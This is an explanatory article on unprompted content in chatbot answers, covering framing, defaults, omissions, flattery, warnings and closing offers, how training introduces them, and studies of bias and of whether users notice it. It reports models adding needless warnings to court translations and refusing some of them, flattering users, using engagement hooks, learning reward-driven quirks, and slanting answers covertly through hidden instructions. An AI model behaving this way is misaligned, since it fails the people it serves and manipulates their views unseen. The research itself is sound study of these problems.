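# Unprompted content in chatbot answers: where it comes from and how to detect it

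## What unprompted content is and how a chatbot comes to produce it

Unprompted content is anything in a chatbot's answer that the user didn't ask for and the request didn't require. It can be a warning, an example, a moral, an offer of further help, or a slant in how the facts are arranged. Some of it appears by chance, but some recurs so regularly that it probably comes from the text the model learned from or from a decision by the company that built it.

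A request as short as "Write a story" leaves a lot of room for unprompted content. The model has to give somebody a name, an age and a home, set the story in some country and decade, and make things turn out well or badly. Suppose it writes about Clara, a widowed clockmaker in a fishing village who learns to forgive her brother. The user chose none of these details, nor the gentle tone or the lesson at the end.

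The name and the lesson are slightly different kinds of content. A story more or less needs a heroine with a name, so the model had to pick one. A default is what a model supplies when the request leaves a choice open. The story didn't need a lesson, since plenty of stories have none. It isn't always clear whether a story needs a particular element, such as a village, but the same tests work for defaults and for additions like the lesson.

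### The forms it takes

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the ChatGPT maker's public description of how its models should behave, is a good source of examples because it sets approved and disapproved answers to the same request side by side. OpenAI wrote them as illustrations, so they are not evidence of how often chatbots give such answers. The examples are still useful, although OpenAI has since retired much of its detailed style guidance, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

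Framing is the angle that selection, order, wording or tone gives to accurate material. In one of OpenAI's invented examples, a user asks whether it is better to adopt a dog or go to a breeder. The answer OpenAI disapproves of begins by saying that many people consider adoption the better choice, then lists only ethical, environmental and social reasons to adopt. Every reason could be true and the reader could still get a one-sided picture. In another example, a user asks whether it is all right to celebrate Independence Day and gets a short lecture on critical reflection and social justice. Slant is a model's tendency to frame an issue the same way across many differently worded requests.

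Emphasis can go wrong even when the topic isn't political. When a user asks about the capital of France, the disapproved answer starts with France's location, history, cuisine and art, and names Paris only in its last sentence. Unprompted content can also come in through examples and associations. When a user asks a voice assistant that is talking about Mount Everest to continue in a Nepalese accent, the assistant adds a mention of brave sherpas along with the accent. Other additions are warnings and disclaimers, such as a remark that efficient graphics-chip code takes a lot of study, or a reminder that the speaker is only a language model. Closing offers and questions are probably the most familiar form. After a good comparison of humans and chimpanzees, the disapproved answer ends with a question about what the user likes best about chimpanzees.

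Omissions are harder to see, but they belong on the list because leaving something out gives more weight to what remains. OpenAI gives the example of a user asking for the story of Tiananmen Square. The answer it disapproves of describes a historic site, its monuments and its national celebrations, but never mentions the protests and killings of 1989. Every statement in such an answer could be true. OpenAI counts "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" as a way of steering the user, alongside outright manipulation.

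The approved answers also contain unrequested material. The balanced reply about dogs ends with an offer of more information, and the approved reply about Independence Day ends with a question about the user's plans. When a user requests an argument that Stalin was a good leader, the approved reply begins with a note that his regime caused the deaths of millions, then gives the argument. So even a company that writes rules against padding and preaching wants some unrequested material in its answers, and the disagreement is over which material to include.

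### Why every answer needs defaults

A chatbot could in principle avoid defaults by asking the user which decade a story is set in, whether it should end happily and how old the clockmaker is. Users would soon lose patience with this, and OpenAI tells its models to avoid "unnecessary or trivial clarifying questions", so the details a user leaves out have to come from somewhere else.

OpenAI writes down default behaviors for its models and lets people override them. It considers working out each choice from general principles impractical and bad for predictability. Its example is a request for code, where the model could either teach with commentary or just deliver something that runs. A hint is enough to override some defaults. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate switches off the guideline against swearing. Other defaults stay in force until a user or developer explicitly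 says otherwise.

No company can write a default for every gap, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announces the October 2026 revision, puts more weight on models using judgment where their instructions do not address the situation. Researchers call a request with such gaps underspecified. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) reports that models can often guess the missing requirements, though not consistently. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports that on programming tasks, models often settle on one reading of an incomplete request and stick to it, so even many answers to the same request give no sign that it could be read another way.

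So an addition is not a fault just because nobody asked for it. We need another test to distinguish Clara's name, which the story required in some form, from the lecture on Independence Day.

### Three questions to put to an addition

*Does it recur across attempts?* A model normally picks each next word partly at random, from a list of candidates with different probabilities, so sending the same story request twice gives two different stories. One story about a clockmaker is therefore almost no evidence that the model defaults to clockmakers. If they appear in most of twenty stories, each from a new conversation, the model does have that default, whatever its cause.

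Content can recur in a chatbot's answers because the request calls for it, as Paris does in every answer about the capital of France. The request here includes everything the user supplied, such as earlier messages, pasted documents or the spelling. If somebody writes "colour", mentions a flat in Leeds and gets a budget in pounds, the request explains the pounds. If a user gives no hint of a country and always gets dollars, the request doesn't explain the dollars. Recurrence and explanation need separate checks because a model can always make the same choice even when the request left it open, as with the programming tasks.

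*Would the user object on noticing it?* The question includes "on noticing it" because framing has much of its effect on readers who have not noticed it. Users would welcome many additions. Someone who asks for a dosing schedule for two medicines will be glad of an unrequested warning that they interact badly. OpenAI treats deliberately withholding information that would materially change someone's understanding as a form of lying, so saying less is not automatically neutral. People will answer this question differently, and a shelter volunteer might see nothing wrong with the one-sided reply about dogs. It is the least measurable of the three questions, but the answer determines whether an addition is worth removing.

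### Where assumptions enter

A chatbot is trained in several stages and then given several layers of text by the company, an outside developer or the user. Each stage and layer can introduce somebody's assumptions. Most companies publish little about their training. Olmo 3 is a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI and its collaborators released the data and code for the whole process. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage.

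In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents, in this case about six trillion tokens (words or parts of words) from crawled web pages, academic PDFs and other sources. If the grandmothers in those documents mostly bake, a grandmother in the model's stories will probably bake too. That assumption comes from thousands of writers who weren't thinking about chatbots. But the developers also influence what the model learns, because they choose which documents to include and which to repeat. The Olmo team repeated text that scored well on its measures of quality, which themselves reflect somebody's opinion about good writing. A shorter "mid-training" stage then gave extra weight to mathematics, code and general knowledge, and mixed in examples of instructions and step-by-step reasoning.

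Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations. The model can pick up the writers' habits along with the content, such as opening with a compliment or closing with a summary. Some examples, including some of those used for Olmo 3, are written by models, so one model's habits can pass into another. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a less obvious source of unprompted content. Developers assemble the training data from separate batches, each meant to teach one behaviour, and a batch can carry accidental patterns. If the requests in a coding batch happen to use unusually formal language, the model may learn to treat formal language as a sign that the user wants code.

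Developers next train the model on preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same request, with the better one marked. If raters slightly favour answers that sound warm, thorough, or careful to mention both sides, training on many thousands of pairs can turn that slight preference into a strong habit. The company also shapes the model's habits through its instructions to raters and its choice of pairs. For the chat version of Olmo 3, the developers adjusted the lengths of answers in the pairs to encourage brevity. Some companies also have a model do part of the judging. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has its model Claude criticise and revise its own answers against a written set of principles, rather than relying on human feedback alone. This shifts some of the influence from the raters to whoever wrote the principles and to the model's interpretation of them.

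In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For a mathematics problem, the score can come from checking the result. No such check exists for a joke or a condolence, so the developer needs a substitute, often a score from another model. The model learns whatever the score favours, which may not be what the developer intended. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an example. The company wanted to reward a playful, "nerdy" personality that users could select, but the reward favoured metaphors about goblins and gremlins. The creatures then appeared in answers to people who had never selected that personality. Companies also reuse model-written answers as examples for later fine-tuning, which can reinforce habits the model learned earlier.

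Unprompted content can also enter after training through the system prompt, text that the model reads before the user's message and that the user usually does not see. This content reflects the assumptions of whoever wrote the prompt, often a business that has built a product on someone else's model. A shop can instruct its assistant not to mention other shops. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and a user who asks for its view gets a flat "No" with no sign that the developer replaced the neutral default. In 2025, a changed prompt also caused Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to keep raising one political subject in unrelated replies.

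Stored memory and user settings are easy to overlook as sources of unprompted content because they are closest to the user. Choosing OpenAI's "Nerdy" personality from a menu felt like stating a preference, but it added a system prompt written by the company, which included an instruction to undercut pretension through playful language. Memory adds facts from earlier conversations, or guesses based on them. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which compares the old and new editions, summarises the new guidance as telling the model to use such information silently or naturally where possible. This makes conversation smoother, but it also makes the source of unprompted content harder to trace. If the chatbot gives Clara a beagle, the cause may be a default that applies to every user or this user's mention of a beagle in March.

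### Intended additions, side effects, chance and error

Designers build in some assumptions deliberately. The 2025 *Model Spec* openly prescribes three "implicit biases" for ambiguous requests. The model should assume that users have roughly the goals of an average, reasonable person, that their intentions are good, and that, unless there is evidence to the contrary, they have a weak preference for self-actualization, kindness, truth and human flourishing. A story about forgiveness would fit the last assumption, but that doesn't prove the assumption produced it. Mowshowitz found that OpenAI removed kindness, among other things, in the 2026 revision, so the relevant edition is the one in force when the company trained the model in question.

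Side effects, like the goblins, are habits that training produced without anyone deciding on them. Murray and colleagues describe such patterns as often invisible to developers, so asking the company may not settle the matter. Other cases fall in between, where an intended rule has unintended effects. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants its model to have, Askell and Carlsmith worry about a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics. If Claude were trained to follow the rule rigidly, even when the advice doesn't serve the person, it might learn to see itself as something that puts its own protection first. The company would have intended the recommendation, but not the self-protective behavior that appeared elsewhere as a result.

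Published guidelines partly help to sort these cases. Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always behave as described, and OpenAI adds that its public version may not include every detail. If a guideline calls for the addition, that is decent evidence of intent. An addition that no guideline mentions may be an accident or the result of an unpublished policy. Users can also resent a deliberate disclaimer or enjoy an accidental mention of a goblin, so intent does not determine whether an addition is welcome.

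Searching for the source of unprompted content is worthwhile only after ruling out random variation. Clara's clocks may have appeared by chance in this one attempt, in which case the training data would hold no specific origin to find. Unprompted content also differs from factual error. Naming Lyon as the capital of France is a wrong answer to the question, whereas adding three true sentences about French cuisine is unprompted content. A statement can be both, as when a model adds an invented statistic to a correct answer. Fact-checking will catch only the false additions, so the one-sided answer about dogs could pass even if every line were checked.

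## Reading one answer against the request

The simplest way to find unprompted content is to compare each sentence of an answer with the request. For a short answer, this takes a few minutes.

1. List what the request asks for, along with anything the user supplied that narrows the answer, such as a place, a budget or a language. Do this before reading the answer, because a fluent answer can make its own contents look like the obvious ones.
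2. Mark each sentence of the answer as asked for, needed or added. A needed sentence covers something the user didn't ask about, but the answer would mislead or endanger the user without it.
3. For each addition, write down the choice the model made and one plausible alternative. If the alternative would have served the request equally well, the request didn't determine the choice.
4. Read the answer again as somebody with different assumptions would, and note what that person would miss. Omissions need their own step because they leave no sentence to mark.

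### A worked example

Suppose a user writes, "My mother is 70 and wants to learn to swim. How should she start?" The answer below is also invented, with numbers added for reference.

> (1) What a wonderful goal, and how lucky she is to have your support! (2) She should start with beginners' lessons from a qualified instructor at her local pool. (3) Private lessons usually cost $40 to $80 each. (4) In the first few lessons she'll practise floating and breathing out underwater, and move on to strokes once those feel comfortable. (5) She should stay where she can stand and never practise alone. (6) Many older beginners are afraid of the water, so progress may be slow. (7) An AI coaching app can help her track her progress. (8) She should see her doctor before starting any new exercise. (9) Would you like me to draw up a six-week plan?

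The user asks only how the mother can start. They give her age and say she wants to learn, but don't mention her country, budget, health or attitude to water.

| Sentence | Mark | Choice made | Plausible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Added | Praise for mother and user | Begin with the advice |
| 2 | Asked for | A paid instructor and a pool | A relative who swims well, or a shallow lake |
| 3 | Added | Private lessons, priced in dollars | Group lessons, another currency or no price |
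| 4 | Asked for | Floating before strokes | A simple stroke from the first lesson |
| 5 | Needed | Two safety rules | None that is equally safe |
| 6 | Added | Age linked to fear and slowness | Retired beginners often have time to practise |
| 7 | Added | An AI product | A notebook, or nothing |
| 8 | Added | A medical check for everybody | A check for people with a heart or lung condition |
| 9 | Added | An offer of more help | Stop, or include the plan |

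Sentence 2 answers the question directly, but it still contains two defaults, the instructor and the pool. A sentence marked "asked for" can therefore include details the user didn't request. Sentence 8 is hard to mark because some people would call a medical check necessary for a 70-year-old and others would call it a reflex. When a mark is doubtful, it is better to note the doubt than to force a decision.

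The last step is to imagine how the answer would serve different people. A woman who will only swim among women would find no mention of women-only sessions, and a person who mainly wants company would find no mention of a group class. The answer would be of little use to someone who can't afford lessons, or who lives in a village with a lake and no pool. No single gap is a fault, because an answer of this length has to leave out nearly everything. Taken together, though, the gaps show that the answer suits a person with money, a pool nearby and a preference for private lessons.

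Researchers have measured several of these kinds of addition in real models, though mostly on tasks quite unlike swimming advice.

### Framing in summaries

Discouraging framing like that in sentence 6 is easier to measure in a summary, because the summary can be compared with its source text. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, had models from five families summarise Amazon product reviews and broadcast news interviews. A grader model (a language model that labels or scores other models' answers) classed each source and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. Averaged across the models, the summary's label differed from the source's in 26.42% of cases.

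Alessa and colleagues also measured emphasis. They split each source into three equal parts and scored how similar in meaning the summary was to each part. If the summary was closer to the first part than to the middle by more than a set margin, they counted it as over-stressing the beginning, and 10.12% of summaries did so. They told the paper's reviewers that the margin was a simple rule of thumb. The count did not use the scores for the final part.

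An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), covers four of the models and breaks the changes down by direction. Most of the changes in product reviews made the text blander. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which occurred in 6% to 7% of summaries for three of the models and 21% for the fourth. In the interviews, negative sources often became neutral, but neutral ones became negative almost as often.

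Some of these changes are probably the grader's mistakes. When the researchers checked it on 500 Amazon reviews, its labels agreed with the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If it independently mislabeled 8% of sources and 8% of summaries, those errors alone could produce mismatched labels in up to about 15% of pairs. The real figure is likely to be lower, since when the grader mislabels a review, it probably mislabels the summary in the same way. In one of the paper's examples, a tablet review praises the apps and the price, complains about storage and battery life, and ends with the customer returning the tablet. The grader labeled the review neutral and the summary negative. The summary does drop some of the praise, but a reader could reasonably call the original negative too.

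Alessa and colleagues also tested whether such changes affect decisions. They report that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a model's summary than after reading the original review. *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, UC San Diego's account of the work, reports a sample of 70 people, who read either reviews or summaries for products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, against 52% for those who read the originals. That is a difference of 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 60%. The price people were willing to pay also rose by 4.5%.

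Seventy people is a small sample. The reported test statistic is consistent with several hundred purchase decisions, so each person probably judged nine or ten products. Decisions by the same person tend to be similar, so they provide less information than the same number of decisions from different people.

The choice of summaries matters more than the sample size. Every summary in the experiment had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one, which happened in only about 4% of the product summaries in the earlier version of the paper. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that such a summary can change what people decide, but weak evidence about ordinary summaries. The more common change, from positive to neutral, might even reduce purchases, but the researchers didn't test it. They also concede that they had no human summarisers to compare with, so the study can't show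 whether a person would have shifted the tone less often.

### Assumed country and culture

The dollar sign in sentence 3 suggests that the model takes its users to be American, but evidence on units gives some reason for caution. Bui, Park and colleagues (2025), in *On Generalization across Measurement Systems*, asked seven openly downloadable models for facts about particular countries without specifying a unit or currency. For income per head in 148 countries, the models answered in US dollars about 80% of the time and in the country's own currency 17% of the time.

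The same models always gave food prices by the kilogram for countries that use kilograms and by the pound for the United States. They also always used kilometres for distances between cities in Germany, Russia, China and Japan. For distances between American cities, they used miles only 73% of the time and kilometres otherwise, which a simple American default does not easily explain.

A better explanation is that models follow the usual convention for each kind of fact. Economists normally report national income in dollars so that countries can be compared, and the models did the same. That default is unhelpful for somebody who thinks in naira, but it is only weak evidence of who the model assumes the user is. Every question in the study also named a country, and the swimming request doesn't, so the study can't show why the answer to that request used dollars.

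Asking for the alternative unit can introduce errors. On food prices in countries that use kilograms, the large model Llama 3.3 70B scored 57 out of 100 for accuracy when asked for kilograms and 29 when asked for pounds. Having the models reason step by step prevented much of this kind of accuracy loss, but it is still wise to check the conversion when requesting an unusual unit.

Cultural assumptions are harder to spot than units because they can be part of an image or a comparison. Chang, Qu and Li (2026), in *Metaphors We Compute By*, asked one Gemini model to complete sentences such as "Time is like ..." for five concepts (time, death, success, family and freedom). They asked for metaphors associated with the United States, Japan, China, India or Brazil, or named no culture, and collected 20 answers for each combination, 600 in total. They then converted each metaphor into a list of numbers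 representing its meaning, and measured whether the metaphors with no culture named were closer to the American ones than to those for each other country.

For time, these "neutral" metaphors were closer to the American ones than to the Indian or Brazilian ones. For death, they were closer to the American ones than to the Chinese, Indian or Brazilian ones. But for success, they were closer to the Japanese metaphors than to the American ones. For freedom, they were closer to the Brazilian metaphors than to the American ones, but closer to the American ones than to the Indian ones. Family showed no clear differences. Of the 20 comparisons, six found the neutral metaphors closer to the American ones, two found them closer to another country's, and 12 were inconclusive.

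"Always Western" is therefore too strong a description even of this one model, mainly because 12 comparisons were inconclusive. The two exceptions are weaker evidence against it, since they only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance and 20 comparisons would be expected to produce about one such result by chance.

An alternative written down in step 3 can be as much of a stock answer as the one it replaces, even if it is written for another culture. In the same study, when the prompt named India and asked about death, 17 of the 20 metaphors used the image of a clay pot breaking and the air inside rejoining the sky.

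### Emphasis on the makers' own field

Sentence 7 recommends an AI product to a woman who wants to swim. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) tested whether models favour AI over other options. The researchers asked 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, 100 questions each, requesting five ranked recommendations on investments, fields of study, careers or start-ups. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. It was in nearly every list about study or start-ups, 61% of the career lists and 41% of the investment lists.

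Trabelsi and colleagues call this prominence rather than bias because nobody can say how often AI ought to appear in such a list. AI may well be one of the five most promising fields to study. All the questions also asked for the top, best or most promising options at present, and the researchers cite other work in which that wording made models recommend AI more often. How often models suggest AI in reply to vaguer questions, like the one about swimming, would have to be measured separately.

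To test for bias, the researchers needed questions with recorded answers, so they took about 2,000 job records from the US Department of Labor. Half had AI-related titles, and the two halves were matched on occupation, industry, state and pay level. On average, the models overestimated salaries by 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others. All 11 models overestimated salaries more for the AI jobs.

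The researchers then swapped only the titles in 495 matched pairs of jobs. An AI title raised the estimated salary by about 10%, while the AI jobs in those pairs had recorded salaries only 2.7% higher than their partners. This is the most direct evidence in the study because nothing else changed, but the swap replaced whole titles, so other words in them may account for some of the effect. The recorded salaries were also "prevailing wages", standard figures for an occupation and area, which might miss part of a real premium for AI skills.

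A general bias towards technology could produce the same salary results. To test this, Trabelsi and colleagues asked the models to estimate how many degrees and certificates American university and college programmes had awarded. The models overestimated the numbers for AI programmes by about 28% more than those for comparable programmes in fields such as computer science and networking. The margin of error runs from 13% to 46%, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but a bias towards computing in general wouldn't explain it.

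### Warnings, praise and closing offers

Unrequested warnings are easiest to identify in translation tasks, because the source text already contains everything the user wants. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) used 100 passages from criminal rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court to create 5,200 requests for a translation or summary in German, French, Italian or English. Three grader models then voted on whether each output contained a warning or caveat about its sensitive subject.

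Of the five models tested, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS added no warnings, while Gemma 4 added them to 8.2% of its summaries and 26.5% of its translations. The rate varied widely with the output language. Gemma added a warning to 41% of its translations into English and to between 20% and 23% of those into the other languages. For Apertus, the rate was 20% in English and 2% in Italian. GPT-OSS refused 7% of the translations and almost 15% of the summaries, so a low rate of warnings doesn't always mean that a model did what was asked.

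The researchers chose the passages for their severity, and most concerned sexual offences or the abuse of children, so the rates would be lower for ordinary documents. The severity also makes the additions matter more. In one example, Gemma calls the act horrific at the start of its summary and ends with a note that the topic is deeply disturbing. Both remarks are fair, but a court clerk didn't ask for them, and Wuhrmann and colleagues point out that staff can take such remarks as an attempt to influence their view of the case. The doctor's visit in sentence 8 is a milder addition but harder to judge, because swimming advice has no source text that determines what belongs in it.

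Praise like that in sentence 1 is common when the conversation invites it. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sent 969 opening messages from casual conversation to 26 recent models. They listed the undesirable behaviours each message might provoke, and a grader model checked the reply for each one. Averaged across the models, the grader found unsolicited praise or flattery in 54% of the replies it checked for that behaviour. This rate doesn't represent everyday use, because the researchers kept messages that had drawn such behaviour from older models and had rewritten two-thirds of them to make it more likely.

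Their list of undesirable behaviours also includes "engagement hooks", which are tactics that prolong a conversation or encourage return visits beyond what the user asked for. This definition helps distinguish closing offers that are useful to the user from those that only keep the user talking. The offer of a six-week plan in sentence 9 probably counts as help, because a plan is a natural next step for somebody who has asked how to start, although the model could have just included a short one. Closing by asking how the user feels about having such a brave mother would be closer to a hook.

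### The limit of a single answer

The marks on the swimming answer are only suspicions, because the AI app, like Clara's clocks, could have appeared by chance. Wuhrmann and colleagues sent each request three times and attributed 27% of the variation in their results to chance differences between attempts at the same request.

An answer with no unprompted content proves just as little. Someone who asked Gemma only once for one of the translations into English would more likely than not have seen no warning.

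Some habits can't be detected from one answer. A careful editor might also write a lukewarm summary of an enthusiastic review. The summary is evidence of a habit only if the model tones down enthusiastic reviews more often than it makes lukewarm ones sound more positive. Checking this requires many answers, and the last two columns of the table list some things to count in them, such as how often the price is given in dollars, in another currency or not at all.

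## How well readers notice slant without help

Most people read a chatbot's answer once, often while doing something else, and few check it sentence by sentence against their request. Several experiments have tested what people notice when reading this way and how much slanted text changes their opinions. They suggest that people miss a lot, although ordinary, untampered answers seem to have only a small effect on their opinions.

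### Opinions after an ordinary summary

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read short accounts of two historical events. These were the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and a 1968 campaign by the Third World Liberation Front, a coalition of student groups, for university courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour. Some read summaries from Wikipedia, and others read factually accurate summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had told GPT-4o to act as a historian and teacher but hadn't asked it to take a political leaning.

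Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The average was 3.47 after the Wikipedia summaries and 3.57 after GPT-4o's default ones.

The average would change by a tenth of a point if one reader in ten moved one step along the scale and the other nine stayed put. The standardised effect size was d = 0.14, so the gap between the two groups' averages was about a seventh of the typical spread in readers' answers. If we picked one reader at random from each group, the GPT-4o reader would hold the more liberal opinion about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the texts made no difference.

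Shu and colleagues describe the change as a shift from a moderate stance to a somewhat liberal one, which makes it sound larger than it is because the two averages happen to fall on either side of 3.5. A better comparison is with another group in the experiment, who read summaries that GPT-4o had written with a deliberately liberal framing and averaged 3.67. The default summaries therefore had about half the effect of the deliberately slanted ones.

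The evidence for the default effect is also fairly weak. When the researchers looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summaries made no significant difference in any group. The groups may have been too small to reveal a small effect, but a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect within each one. The experiment also covered only two events. GPT-4o tended to give a liberal framing to a wide range of similar events, but the researchers didn't test those summaries on readers.

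The result also depends on using Wikipedia as the comparison text. Wikipedia's editors select and order facts too, so the experiment can't show which text was slanted, only that the two texts left readers with slightly different opinions. Somebody who thinks Wikipedia underplays the strikers' case could see GPT-4o's version as a correction.

### Bias that people took for balance

Shu and colleagues measured opinions but not whether anybody noticed the framing. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) measured both, in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote short essays on public issues, and some had an autocomplete tool whose suggestions the researchers had deliberately biased.

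In the first experiment described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. GPT-3.5 offered some of them phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing the tab key. One control group wrote without help, and another group read a list of the model's arguments before writing.

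On a five-point scale, participants who had the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position than those who wrote without help. Dolan reports that the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions also shifted. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so some of the influence seems to come from writing alongside the tool rather than from the arguments alone.

In the second experiment, 1,097 participants, whose opinions the researchers had recorded weeks earlier, wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who received biased suggestions moved from their earlier positions towards the suggested ones, while the control group didn't move.

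Most participants who had the tool seemed unaware that it was biased or had influenced them. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that roughly three-quarters called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Most also rejected the idea that the tool had influenced them. The three-quarters figure may overstate how many people missed the bias, since a person can notice that an argument is one-sided and still find it reasonable.

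Researchers planted the bias in these experiments, so the results show what people can miss but don't measure how biased an ordinary writing assistant is. The half-point shift is not an estimate of everyday influence. Neither is the effect on shoppers, because researchers had picked product summaries that were too positive.

People detected planted bias more often in open conversation, though far from always. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Democrats and Republicans chatted with GPT-3.5. For most of them, the model had hidden instructions to lean liberal or conservative. Participants used it to learn about obscure topics such as covenant marriage, and to divide a city budget among public safety, education, veterans and welfare. On the whole, those given a biased model shifted their opinions and budgets towards its slant, even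 when they belonged to the opposite party.

Fisher and colleagues asked participants afterwards whether the model was biased, and 54% of those who had used a biased one said it likely or definitely was. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many people said the same about the neutral model, because someone who suspects every chatbot of bias would also count as having detected it.

Noticing the bias didn't measurably reduce its influence. This is only weak evidence that noticing doesn't help, because the groups were small and people weren't randomly assigned to notice or not. For example, people who got the most biased answers may also have been the most likely to notice the bias.

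The bias may have been hard to see partly because the biased and neutral models used a similar mix of persuasion techniques in the conversations, such as appeals to values or authority. A participant watching for pushy language would have found about as much of it in the neutral model's replies. The models differed more in emphasis. The conservative one talked about safety and the sacrifices of veterans, while the liberal one talked about equity and vulnerable residents.

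Readers can miss even a label that discloses advertising. For *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), researchers put advertising into chatbot answers and added a disclosure based on Google's label for sponsored search results. Of the 60 people shown the disclosure, 27 noticed it, four clicked on it, and 29 did neither.

### Asking people to judge an answer

People perceive slant when asked to look for it. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 language models and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025), Stanford's account of the work, reports that users perceived nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the questions as left-leaning. Both Republicans and Democrats perceived this slant, although Republicans saw a stronger one.

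The perceived slant varied by company. Models from Google and DeepSeek were, on average, statistically indistinguishable from neutral, while OpenAI's seemed the most left-leaning. Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture* describes a later round of ratings in which xAI's Grok seemed furthest left. The models in that round came out no later than the summer of 2025, so these rankings are a poor guide to current products.

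Raters could notice omissions as well as one-sided wording. When the researchers asked whether the United States should keep the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued that abolishing it promotes fairness. The answer didn't mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime, and raters judged it left-leaning.

When the researchers also prompted models to take a neutral stance, raters found the answers less biased, better and more trustworthy. Hall reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher marks for quality to answers that raters had judged unslanted. This link may be partly circular, because people who like an answer are probably more willing to call it unslanted. Hall also warns that neutrality is not the same as truth, so an accurate answer can still strike people as slanted.

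### Why raters notice what writers miss

The raters in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study had an easier task than the essay writers. The researchers showed them a finished answer and asked whether it was slanted and in which direction. The essay writers saw suggestions a phrase at a time, while working out what to say next, and were asked about balance only afterwards, when their opinions had already moved. Suggestions close to a person's new opinion may well look more balanced than they would have before it changed.

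A survey average can also reveal a slant that most raters don't see. Suppose 35% of raters call an answer left-leaning, 20% call it right-leaning and 45% see no slant. With thousands of raters, the average would be clearly to the left, even though 65% saw no left-wing slant. The Stanford result therefore doesn't show that a typical reader would spot the slant in a single answer.

Prior knowledge probably matters too. Many Americans know the main arguments about the death penalty and can notice when one is missing, but far fewer know enough about the Seattle General Strike to notice what a summary leaves out. If so, people are worst at detecting slant when they use a chatbot to learn about something new. Knowledge can't be the whole explanation, though, since the death penalty was also one of the essay topics.

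People may not notice a problem even when they are asked directly and have a neutral answer for comparison. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people 11 pairs of chatbot answers, each with a manipulative version and a neutral one. Without revealing this, they asked whether anything in either answer felt manipulative or deceptive.

Of the 34 people, 31 objected when an answer to a question about bedroom lighting recommended particular products. Only 19 objected to an overlong explanation of a simple coding bug, and 17 to excessive flattery. Some took the flattery for ordinary politeness and the length for thoroughness. Others cared mainly about whether the answer solved the problem, and said afterwards that everything had been fine. People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly were not clearly better at spotting the manipulation.

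The sample was small, and most of these patterns aren't political. But as in the other experiments, people readily noticed an addition that looked like an advertisement and often missed one that looked like a normal part of a helpful answer.

### Whether warnings help

In the second essay experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others straight afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in their attitudes, though a warning should help if people miss slant because they aren't looking for it.

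Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, got a very different result. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total, participants discussed a political topic with a model instructed to change their minds. Some first read a short warning that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. The warnings reduced the change in attitudes by about 48% (margin of error 37% to 60%). Telling people which side the model would argue for made no significant further difference.

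The reduction was about two points on a 100-point scale. People who received no warning moved by about eight points on average, so two points would be closer to a quarter than a half. But the average of eight is very uncertain, and the percentage and the point estimate weight the topics differently, so "about half" is better treated as a rough figure.

A third experiment suggests that the content of the warning matters. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT, such as the belief that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. The model was instructed to argue for the view that most academic economists hold, without making up evidence. A general notice that AI systems may be biased had no measurable effect. A warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured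 the opposing party reduced the change in belief by 23%. A stronger version, with details of the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reduced it by 28%.

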